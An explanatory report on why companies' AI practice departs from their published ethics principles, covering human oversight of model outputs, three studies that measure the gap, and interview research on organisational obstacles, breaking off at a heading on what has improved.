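# Why companies' AI practice departs from their stated ethics, and what human review of model outputs can do about it

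## What companies promise about AI and where people can check it

AI ethics principles are public statements of the values that should guide a company's work on artificial intelligence, such as fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. Most large AI developers have them, and so do many companies that only buy AI from others. These companies do not always follow their principles in the AI they build and use. Regulators, courts and researchers now ask how far practice departs from the principles, why it does, and whether human review of AI systems and their outputs can bring practice closer to the principles.

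Companies began to write such statements around 2016. Microsoft drew up its first set of principles that year, according to its *Our approach to responsible AI*. In January 2017, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented three principles (purpose, transparency and skills) at the World Economic Forum, and Fortune (2017) reported that she had also outlined them to IBM's staff. IBM also promised human control, writing in *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era* that the products and services containing its AI "will and should remain within human control". Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018) set out six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. In June 2018, Google published seven principles and a list of four kinds of application that it would not pursue. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the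 principles "concrete standards" rather than theoretical concepts.

### Values and commitments

Some of Google's promises were concrete enough for outsiders to check, and others were not. The fourth principle, "Be accountable to people", promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". An outsider would probably struggle to show that Google had broken this promise, because Google decides what is appropriate. Google also promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people. An outsider can check that by finding the contract, looking at the product, and asking whether it is a weapon. Google added that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, and people could still disagree about a technology's "principal purpose", but they would be disagreeing about facts.

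A commitment is a promise specific enough that an outsider could check whether the company kept it. If a health insurer announces that "a clinician decides every denial", a patient's lawyer can ask for the file and see whether a clinician signed it, and when. If the insurer announces only that "we are accountable to people", no document could prove it wrong.

Many promises fall between a value and a commitment. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing their models and for acting when the models reach dangerous capabilities. Under one such rule, which Microsoft describes in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company will pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". The promised action is definite, and outsiders would probably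 notice if a launch stopped, but the condition for pausing is much less definite because Microsoft itself judges whether its mitigation is sufficient.

### From a principle to a customer

An invented example will help to show where a principle can lose its force. A bank uses an AI assistant to help decide on loans to small businesses. Between the bank's published ethics and a customer there are five steps:

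1. Principle. The bank publishes the sentence "We treat every customer fairly, and people remain accountable for our decisions."
2. Internal rule. Staff turn the sentence into instructions. A loan officer must read the file and approve each refusal before the letter goes out, and the assistant may not use the applicant's postcode.
3. Release decision. A committee looks at the test results and decides whether the branches get the assistant.
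4. Model output. The assistant reads an application from a self-employed electrician who wants to buy a van, and recommends refusal on the ground of irregular income.
5. Effect on the customer. The electrician receives the letter, does not buy the van, and turns down a job that needed it.

A company's responsible AI work consists of the staff, procedures and tools it uses to put its principles into effect. In the bank, most of that work goes into writing the internal rule and preparing the release decision. The rule is hard to write because "fairly" in the published sentence could mean that the assistant refuses men and women at the same rate, or that it refuses creditworthy men and women at the same rate. The two can conflict, so somebody has to choose between them.

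Microsoft is one company that has built a version of this path. It turned its principles into an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019 and has revised it several times since. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a project goes to a "Sensitive Uses" review when its foreseeable use or misuse could, among other things, have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities. A loan assistant would presumably qualify. The programme received more than 450 submissions in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and a tenth of those, or about a dozen, involved financial services.

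### Two places to check

People can check the bank's assistant before its release and again once it produces outputs. In release review, people check before launch whether a company should deploy a model or product at all. In output review, a person checks individual model outputs, before or after they take effect. Microsoft argues that companies need both. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says organisations must be able to see what their systems are doing and intervene, "not just assess them before deployment".

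According to Google, its release reviewers consult internal experts on privacy, security and fairness, may ask for technical tests or changes, and then decide whether the company should pursue the application. If the question could affect several products, a council of senior executives decides. Decisions can serve as precedents for later cases. Reviewers in any such arrangement need stop authority, which is the power to delay, block or withdraw a deployment without the consent of those who profit from it. A committee that can only advise the head of lending, for example, does not have this power.

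The two reviews catch different faults. The bank's release committee sees test results for thousands of past applicants, so it can notice that the assistant refuses the self-employed far too often. It cannot review the electrician's case, because the electrician has not yet applied. The loan officer sees the electrician's file and might notice that the "irregular" income comes from seasonal work and is steady from year to year. But an officer who reads one file at a time may find every refusal reasonable and never notice that the refusals are concentrated in one trade or one part of town.

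For that reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight of a running system into layers. Someone corrects individual outputs in real time. Someone else reviews the results in aggregate, over days or weeks, and has the system retrained or redesigned if a pattern looks wrong. Compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. In the bank, the aggregate check uses records of past outputs, and a bad enough result sends the assistant back to the release committee.

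The share of faulty outputs that human review catches depends on two numbers. The review share, *r*, is the fraction of outputs that a person checks. The detection rate, *d*, is the fraction of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches among those checked. If the bank picks files at random, its officers catch *r* × *d* of all the faulty refusals. For example, if they read half the files and spot 60% of the faulty refusals in them, they miss 70% of all the faulty refusals.

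### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Companies and regulators use standard terms for a person's role in overseeing an AI system. A human in the loop approves each output. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. A human in command decides whether the organisation uses the system, and for what.

People often confuse being "in the loop" with being "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clear test: whether the output would still appear if the person were absent. If it would not, the person is in the loop, and if it would, the person is on the loop. Suppose the bank's refusal letters cannot leave until an officer clicks "approve". That officer is in the loop, because the letters would wait if the officer were off sick. If the letters instead leave at six every evening unless an officer stops them, the officer is on the loop, because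 the letters would all go out even if the officer were away. The officer's screen may look much the same in both cases.

Both designs exist in current products. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork asks for the user's explicit approval before it takes a sensitive action. Its Browse with Copilot shows the user each action in real time and lets the user interrupt. The human in command of the bank's assistant is whoever decided that it would handle small-business loans but not mortgages, and can withdraw it.

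The timing of review also matters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that overseeing a running system may matter more than checks before deployment, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux add that the number of hours that pass is irrelevant. If the bank holds a week's letters and an officer reads them on Friday before they go out, the officer can still help the electrician. If the letters went out on Monday, Friday's reading can improve next week's decisions, but it can't help the electrician unless the bank reopens the case.

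These terms don't describe how well the person does the job. By Baum and Laux's definition, a person who must sign off on an output is in the loop, even if the sign-off has become routine. An officer who has forty seconds per file, no access to the applicant's accounts and a manager who dislikes overrides still meets that definition. This is nominal review, in which a person formally approves the output but lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight of this sort creates an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do it.

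Even an officer with time and authority may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The EDPS argues that if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated. The EU's Court of Justice has taken a partly similar view. Baum and Laux note that, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. On that view, the bank may have decided about the electrician before the loan officer opened the file.

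"A human is in the loop" is a weak promise unless the company also explains what that human does. The EDPS (2026) asks organisations to define their oversight clearly, document it, and make it stricter where the risk to people is higher.

### Four things that people call "the gap"

Critics often describe a gap between a company's stated ethics and its AI practice. They may mean any of four situations, and the electrician's letter could arise in each.

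The simplest departure from stated ethics, and the only plain breach, is a broken commitment. The bank published the commitment "a loan officer approves every refusal", but the electrician's letter went out without an officer's approval. To prove the breach, a critic needs the published sentence and the record of the case. Counting such breaches would be a poor way to measure a company's ethics, though, because a company that makes no specific commitments has none to breach.

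A different problem arises when a company never turns its principle into a rule. The bank has published only "we treat every customer fairly", and nobody has written down what this requires of the assistant. The refusal may well be unfair, but no employee disobeyed an instruction, because there was none. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) describes this as the usual situation. Some critics attribute it to ethics washing, which means using ethical statements to improve a company's reputation without changing its decisions. A less cynical explanation is that companies did not finish the work. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a review of declarations by governments and international bodies, classifies ethics as declarative, procedural or institutionalised according to how enforceable it is. The bank's principle is still only declarative under this classification.

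Companies can also rewrite a principle before it binds them. If the bank had promised an officer's approval for every refusal, but replaced that promise with "appropriate human oversight" a month before launch, the electrician's letter could go out unread without breaking any promise still in force. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google dropped the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" comes from the current version, Google's *AI Principles*. A critic has to compare the old text with the new one to see the gap, and the company can fairly reply that it never promised to keep the old one forever.

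Finally, outsiders cannot verify some practices. The bank says an officer reads every refusal, which may be true, but neither the electrician nor a journalist can see the approval log. When Google published its principles in 2018, CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai had not specified how the company would be accountable for following them. A lack of evidence in such cases does not prove misconduct. The bank could settle the matter by letting an independent auditor compare the log with the letters it sent.

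## How large the gap is, and how it is measured

Researchers can rarely see internal records like the bank's approval log. They work mostly from what companies publish, so even large studies do not count kept and broken promises. Three studies come closest to measuring the gap. In a survey of what nearly 3,000 companies disclose about AI, about one in eight reported a policy on human oversight. When researchers scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the White House, the average company had public evidence for about half of what it promised. Experts who graded the safety practices of nine AI developers gave none higher than a C+. None of these results gives the actual size of the gap, because each study measured something slightly different from whether practice follows principle.

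### What 2,972 companies disclose

The survey *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) used each company's annual and sustainability reports, its web pages on governance and AI, and its privacy and security policies. A language model read these documents and filled in a questionnaire about the company. The researchers told it to answer a question only where a document stated the answer explicitly. If the documents gave no answer, or only an incomplete or ambiguous one, the question was coded "insufficient information".

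That rule affects how to read nearly every percentage in the survey. If the bank had a loan officer read every refusal but had never said so publicly, it would get the same code as a bank that sends every refusal unread and says nothing about it. The survey reports that 12.4% of companies have a human-oversight policy. The other 87.6% either say they have no such policy or don't say whether they have one.

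| What the company reports | Share of companies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,300 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,190 |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% | 920 |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% | 836 |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% | 460 |
| A policy ensuring that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 370 |
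| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% | 80 |

Companies report far more about strategy and boards than about the controls that would affect an individual output. One would expect this if many of them never turned their principles into rules. But the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also point out that companies can formalise and communicate a board structure more easily than their underlying processes. A new board committee goes into the annual report, whereas the instructions for a loan officer may be in a staff manual that no outsider reads.

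At least seven in ten companies that publish an AI strategy have no human-oversight policy that the researchers could find. Even if every company with an oversight policy also had an AI strategy, only 28% of those with a strategy would have such a policy (12.4 divided by 43.7, using the totals).

However, a strategy doesn't necessarily include ethical principles. A company whose published strategy is entirely about cutting costs doesn't betray any stated ethics by saying nothing about oversight. In an earlier round of the same project, Thomson Reuters reported that 71% of the companies with a strategy included principles such as "ethical", "safe" or "trustworthy". On this evidence, the remaining 29% arguably have no gap to measure.

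Companies that report one control tend to report others. Of the 836 companies that report an impact assessment (a study of the harm an AI system could do), 28.7%, or about 240, also report a human-oversight policy. Among the 2,136 companies that report no assessment, the share works out at about 6%. The 836 may be better run, or they may simply publish more, and it is unclear from the survey which explanation is right. Nearly 600 companies say they assess the risks of their AI but don't report a human-oversight policy. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO argue that assessments and oversight policies should go together, because an assessment identifies where harm could occur and an oversight policy sets out who steps in.

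The kind of assessment matters too. About 18% of all companies report a data protection assessment, 7% a human rights assessment, and 5% an ethical assessment. A data protection assessment of the bank's assistant would cover how it handles the electrician's financial records, but might not cover whether it treats the self-employed fairly.

Only 13% of companies report following a formal governance framework, such as the risk-management guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. (This share is also given as 28.7% in the survey, apparently by mistake, since nearly nine in ten companies name no framework according to the accompanying text.) Over half of that 13% cite the EU's AI Act. Companies that sell AI in Europe are legally required to follow the Act, so their citing it tells us little about their own ethics.

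### Who was in the survey, and who checked it

The researchers chose the 2,972 companies by giving more places to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, and by favouring companies within each sector that had a high market value and many employees. Large companies disclose more, with about 60% of those worth at least $50 billion reporting an AI strategy, against 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. So a random sample of the world's companies would probably give lower figures throughout.

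The survey itself also relied on human review of the language model's outputs. Analysts checked the model's work while developing the method, and later spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. If they checked exactly 10%, the review share *r* was 0.1, and even perfect reviewers would have caught only about a tenth of the coding errors directly. They could have caught more if the model repeated the same error, because one example would be enough to reveal the pattern. The published method gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how many companies the model put in the wrong category.

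The researchers invited companies to review and supplement their entries, which could have corrected some of these errors, but the acknowledgements thank only 14 companies for sharing their practices. For nearly all the others, the survey's description is based on documents, and nobody at the company has confirmed it.

The survey is still useful if people quote it as a survey of disclosure, but they don't always do so. It found that 72% of companies do not report any AI impact assessment. In *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, Fowler (2026) wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". Fowler is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's own director of responsible business, and she mentions elsewhere in the article that companies may have policies they don't publish. The survey report also includes the caveat that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction". If even a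 small fraction of the companies that report no assessments carry them out privately, Fowler's claim is false, even though the survey's finding is still correct.

### Promises to the White House

A better test would start from particular companies' promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly shown by the end of 2024.

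Wang and colleagues first had to decide what the companies had promised, which was not easy. For example, the companies had agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", meaning the staff who deal with abuse and other harms from a company's products. This is closer to a value than to a checkable promise. The researchers took 30 phrases from the text, turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, and wrote criteria for a yes. To earn the point for this commitment, a company had to name its trust and safety team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

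Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators took 480 decisions. Two of the four researchers each made all 480 independently, and they agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The researchers call this substantial agreement, though two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed. They attribute much of the initial disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording, which seems right. If two careful readers with the same documents disagree a quarter of the time about whether a company has kept its promises, the company can probably defend either answer.

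OpenAI scored highest at 83%, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The published abstract gives the average as 52%, and the body of the paper gives it as 53.3%. The sixteen company scores listed there average 52.5%, so the discrepancy looks like a minor error.

The 52% score reflects only what companies published about their own conduct, so it isn't the share of promises they kept. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator required. Wang and colleagues ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly out of fairness, because this rule let companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. But apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, so a company could keep a promise in private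 and score zero for it.

The promise to protect model weights shows the problem well. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it describes are consistent with 17%.) Some of the 11 may have poor security. Others may have good security that would be unwise to describe in detail, and a few mostly don't develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators for weight security, so evidently a company can say something about its protections without giving much away.

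Other scores are probably too high. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace where they came from. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images, and they got full marks largely because the promise didn't apply to them. There were eight such companies and four indicators, so this could account for up to 32 of the roughly 250 points the researchers awarded in the whole study.

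Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A critic would say the scoring ought to reveal this kind of gap. The researchers chose the generous rule to have a consistent baseline. A stricter rule would have required them to weigh encryption's benefits for privacy against its harm to children, and a yes-or-no indicator cannot express that judgement.

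Even when a company deserves a point, its promise may not have changed what it did. Every company satisfied the indicator "Report capabilities", but a company that sells a model already has a reason to tell customers what it can do. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. Measuring the effect of the promises would require knowing what the companies would have done without them.

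### Expert grades for nine AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, graded each company on this evidence in the areas that matched their expertise, and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six results.

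Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

The reviewers grade each company's safety practices against absolute standards, and a company's own promises are only part of what they consider. Even so, these grades are often taken as evidence that companies break their word. The institute encouraged this reading of the previous edition when Cumming (2025) announced the results under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. After the summer edition, Axios also emphasized pledges in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the reviewers did find that four leading developers had weakened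 promises to pause development.

The index is a reasonable guide to which developer is the most careful, but a ranking by how far each developer departs from its stated ethics could easily be different. Mistral came last, but it has no published safety framework, so it has hardly any promise on that subject to break. Anthropic came first even though it was one of the four that weakened a pledge. A company can keep its few promises and still fail, or fall well short of many and still come top because it does more than its competitors.

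Meta satisfied two-thirds of the White House indicators but got a D+ from the index's reviewers. OpenAI satisfied 83% and got a C. The 17 months between the two evidence dates may explain part of the difference. Most of it probably comes from the method, because a company gets a White House point for showing that it does something, while the index's reviewers judge whether it does enough.

Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a C in 2026, but its score dropped only from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing a grade boundary at 2.3. (One passage in the 2026 edition still gives OpenAI a C+.) The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators between editions, on safety incidents and military use. Larger falls, such as DeepSeek's from 1.02 to 0.47, are harder to dismiss.

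### Does the publisher's position matter?

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral observer. On its home page, it describes its "policy advocacy" in the United States, the EU and elsewhere, and asks visitors to take action. Some panel members have also taken public positions on AI policy. Sneha Revanur, for example, runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are especially open to objection. One rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company might reject that statement for honest reasons and still be careful with the models it sells, so its refusal does not seem to belong in a measure of how openly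 it shares information.

The effect on the final grades is probably small. If the reviewers weighted every indicator in that area equally, the two indicators would make up a fifth of one area out of six, or about 3% of the overall grade. Getting a full score rather than zero on both would then raise the overall grade by about 0.14 points. That could move a company across a grade boundary, but it couldn't raise Meta to Google DeepMind's level. The institute also publishes the evidence the reviewers saw, so a sceptical reader can ignore both indicators and judge the rest.

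A more serious limitation is that the Future of Life Institute can't check most of what companies tell it. It acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful", and that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, which covers internal matters such as whistleblower protections. Those answers are also the companies' own accounts.

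The index contains one kind of evidence that the other two studies lack. To grade companies on current harms, its reviewers saw how models performed on safety tests run by outsiders, along with news reports and lawsuits about harm. They gave xAI a failing grade in this area and criticised it over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of people, including minors. xAI could not have hidden this evidence by making statements about its values. Of the evidence in the three studies, this comes closest to showing what happens when an output reaches a person. But the safety tests cover only some harms, and many of the lawsuits rest on allegations that no court has yet decided.

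### Disclosure is not conduct

Most of the evidence in all three studies is what companies have chosen to publish. This can mislead in both directions, because a company may do careful work without describing it, or publish an excellent policy and still be careless. If the bank publishes a human-oversight policy but its loan officers carry out only nominal review, the survey still counts the bank among the 12.4%.

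Some simple arithmetic shows how far the truth could be from that figure. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the companies reporting an oversight policy have only nominal review, and that a fraction *b* of the others have real oversight which they don't report. The share of companies with real oversight is then

0.124 × (1 − *a*) + 0.876 × *b*.

If half of the reported policies are nominal and no other company has real oversight, about 6% of companies have real oversight. If every reported policy is real and a fifth of the other companies oversee their AI without reporting it, the share is about 30%. Nobody knows what share of reported policies are nominal or what share of the other companies have unreported oversight. The second unknown matters more because seven times as many companies lack a reported policy as have one, so a modest rate of unreported oversight could outweigh a high rate of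 nominal policies.

Silence about a practice can be evidence that a company doesn't follow it, since companies normally publicize good practice, but this seems to hold only for some practices. Wang and colleagues were surprised that companies averaged only 34% on the commitment to encourage outsiders to report security flaws, mainly by offering rewards. A reward attracts no reports if nobody has heard of it, so a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it, and silence suggests that there is no reward. Silence about the security of model weights is much weaker evidence, because a company has a respectable reason to keep those details private.

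Human oversight probably falls somewhere in between. A bank could easily announce that an officer reads every refusal, and it would gain some goodwill by doing so. But the announcement would also give the electrician's lawyer a specific promise to check, so a cautious bank might not make one. The low figure of 12.4% is therefore some evidence that real oversight is uncommon, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

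More disclosure alone would not solve the problem, because a company scored on what it publishes can raise its score by publishing more without changing how its loan officers work. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for disclosures that outsiders can verify, and suggest that companies report what they did about each commitment six months after making it. In the bank's case, a useful report would include how many refusals officers read, how long they spent on each, and how many they overturned. An auditor would need enough access to the approval log to confirm the figures.

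## How a principle loses force inside a company

Since about 2019, researchers have been asking people who do responsible AI work in companies what happens between a stated principle and the eventual product, which company publications don't show. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 of these studies, published up to August 2025. More than 120 report that companies give responsible AI work less priority than developing AI, and more than 100 report that the tools and guidance are too abstract for their intended users.

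*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is an older study, but still useful for its detail on daily work. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. (The Stanford HAI brief summarises this research.) It explains their accounts using decoupling, a concept from the sociology of organisations in which an organisation's formal policies diverge from its daily work or its results. Staff may not follow a policy, or they may follow it without achieving its purpose. The bank's loan officers, for example, might not read the refusals, or they might read every one while the letters stay as unfair as before.

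Suppose that the bank's directors meant what they published, "We treat every customer fairly", and that the lending department now wants an AI assistant.

### Wording that yields no requirement

An engineer can't test an assistant against the word "fairly". Some of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had recommended software that compares a model's performance across demographic groups. One recalled that engineers responded by asking, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer in law or in the company's rules.

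The engineers' question is reasonable but hard to answer. Suppose 100 salaried and 100 self-employed people apply to the bank for loans, and 80 of the salaried and 60 of the self-employed would repay. An assistant that approved exactly those 140 people would satisfy a measure called equal opportunity, which requires the same approval rate in both groups among people who would repay. But it would approve the self-employed at only 75% of the rate for the salaried (60 divided by 80), so it would fail a disparate impact test that compared approval rates across whole groups and set the threshold at 80%.

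According to Deng and colleagues, interview studies from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found that people who wanted to use fairness software didn't understand the difference between these two measures. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every measure in the software, whether or not it was appropriate, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. The bank's team could do the same by reporting only the equal-opportunity result, and this would break no rule because the principle didn't specify which result mattered.

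More guidance has not solved this. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. It found that their companies were still struggling to apply the guidelines that large technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of building a system. In interviews from 2024 and 2025, practitioners reported similar trouble with their own companies' policies. In lending, the law also limits how lenders may collect and use demographic data, so a bank may lack the records it needs to compare groups.

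### No owner, or an owner without a budget

The bank might next appoint a head of responsible AI. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people in such jobs describe severe understaffing. Companies assign engineers to the models first, leaving few to test for fairness. Even the senior people responsible for fairness work often spend their hiring budget on product development. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

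Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff usually could not require a product team to change anything. They had to persuade people, and sometimes ask the product team to pay for the ethics work from its project budget. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, would find out who had influence in a team before presenting results to it. Another, Ayesha, said she had to contact engineers often enough to get help but not so often that she annoyed them.

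Ethics staff worked most closely with the teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so the products that most needed scrutiny probably got the least. A director at a large technology company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" there, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

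Support won by persuading individual managers doesn't last, because technology companies reorganise often. James, a doctoral student, had three different bosses during a three-month internship. If a bank's head of responsible AI spends a year persuading the lending manager to test an AI assistant on self-employed applicants, and that manager then moves to mortgages, the head of responsible AI has to start over with the new manager.

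### A launch date that someone else sets

Few of the people in these studies describe colleagues who oppose ethics. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that "no one was antagonistic to it" but that there was pressure to release the product. Product managers decide how their teams spend their time, and company leaders set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. A former engineer said sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of a launch.

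The launch date often determines how thorough the check is. Many practitioners in the review by Deng and colleagues had to work within the product team's schedule and budget, and some could test for bias only superficially, though they wanted to do more. Leaders often pushed back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. At the bank, a proper comparison of salaried and self-employed applicants might take six weeks, because someone has to match old applications with repayment records. If the head of responsible AI hears about the assistant three weeks before the branches get it, that comparison won't be done, even though nobody decided against it.

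Small companies seem to have a harder time. Founders and staff at start-ups recognised that they should test for bias, but they worried about the company's survival and had no team dedicated to it.

### Performance measures that reward shipping

Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, a single figure such as revenue or monthly users that every team is meant to improve and that people's promotions depend on. Dave thought that quarterly goals eventually take priority, however much people want to do a good job. Early in his career, someone had told him that if the chief executive ever made ethics or fairness a North Star metric, it would change everything.

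James interned at a company that made its money by keeping people engaged, and his job was to find out whether it should slow some of that activity down to prevent harm. The product team didn't have to prove that its feature was harmless, but to win the argument, James's team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing things down. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before.

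This burden of proof is especially hard to meet for preventive work. If the bank fixes the assistant before launch, the electrician gets his loan. No quarterly report will show that he might have been refused, but the extra weeks of testing show up immediately as a delay.

Some ethics staff deal with this by changing their vocabulary. Kate, who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is sensible when the two aims coincide, as they would if the assistant were turning away profitable self-employed customers, but it leaves her without an argument when the fairer product earns less. Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed similarly complained that, in their experience, making a business case for ethics was more likely to produce surface-level compliance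 than real change.

### A late check and a complete file

Product teams often came to the ethics staff after they had trained a model and shortly before they launched it. Ali and colleagues heard that reviews went much better when they started at the design stage. Gabriel, an ethics specialist, thought early involvement would remove most of the product teams' anger, and wondered why they came so late. The previous steps explain this fairly well, since a team with a fixed launch date and no reward for consulting early has little reason to do so.

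A late check is also shallow, and more effort can't fully fix that. Deng and colleagues report that most fairness software examines a model's outputs and gives much less help with earlier choices, such as how to define the problem and which data to use. Suppose the bank's developers decided in the first week to treat irregular income as a sign of risk. Changing that decision then would have taken an afternoon's discussion, but by launch it means retraining the assistant and repeating the tests. Several people told Ali and colleagues about cases where the right solution was not to use AI for the feature at all, but hardly anyone will propose that three weeks before a launch.

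The paperwork remains after a principle loses force. Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise, and many said they completed documentation for compliance. Deng and colleagues connect this with research on American employment law. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman showed how companies responded to vague anti-discrimination rules by building up personnel departments and formal procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of diligence, even where a company's treatment of employees hadn't changed. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy, and Deng and colleagues suspect that it may already be emerging in responsible AI.

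The bank's file could be in perfect order. It would show that the committee met, that the team ran a fairness test, and that the head of responsible AI signed the form. A form that asks "Have you assessed fairness?" invites the answer yes. Deng and colleagues would have regulators ask companies how they acted on the risks they found and why they accepted the trade-offs they did, which is harder to answer without having done something. Advice that nobody acts on seems to be common: in an earlier survey of algorithm auditors, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. (One ignored recommendation was enough to count.)

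### How much the interviews can prove

This account of the failure is plausible, and people in many different jobs have given it independently, but the evidence is mostly what they told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how a launch date leaves too little time for a fairness test, but they can't establish how often this happens across companies or how much moving the date would help.

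The figure of 120 studies means that about three-quarters of the studies report the problem, not that three-quarters of companies have it. Researchers who ask about obstacles are likely to hear about some, and Ali and colleagues told their participants that they were interested in "organizational barriers and challenges". They contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, but people with the worst stories may be legally unable to, so it is unclear which way this biases the result.

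The samples are also narrow. Deng and colleagues put the share of studies with participants from the United States at about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Either way, only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the research concerns older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applications, and very little was done inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies may fail in the same way, but these studies are weak evidence for it.

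Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. One of the four researchers on the Stanford study worked at Google. These ties seem unlikely to explain the main finding, which is unflattering to the researchers' employers. They give more reason for caution about the review's positive findings.

### What has improved

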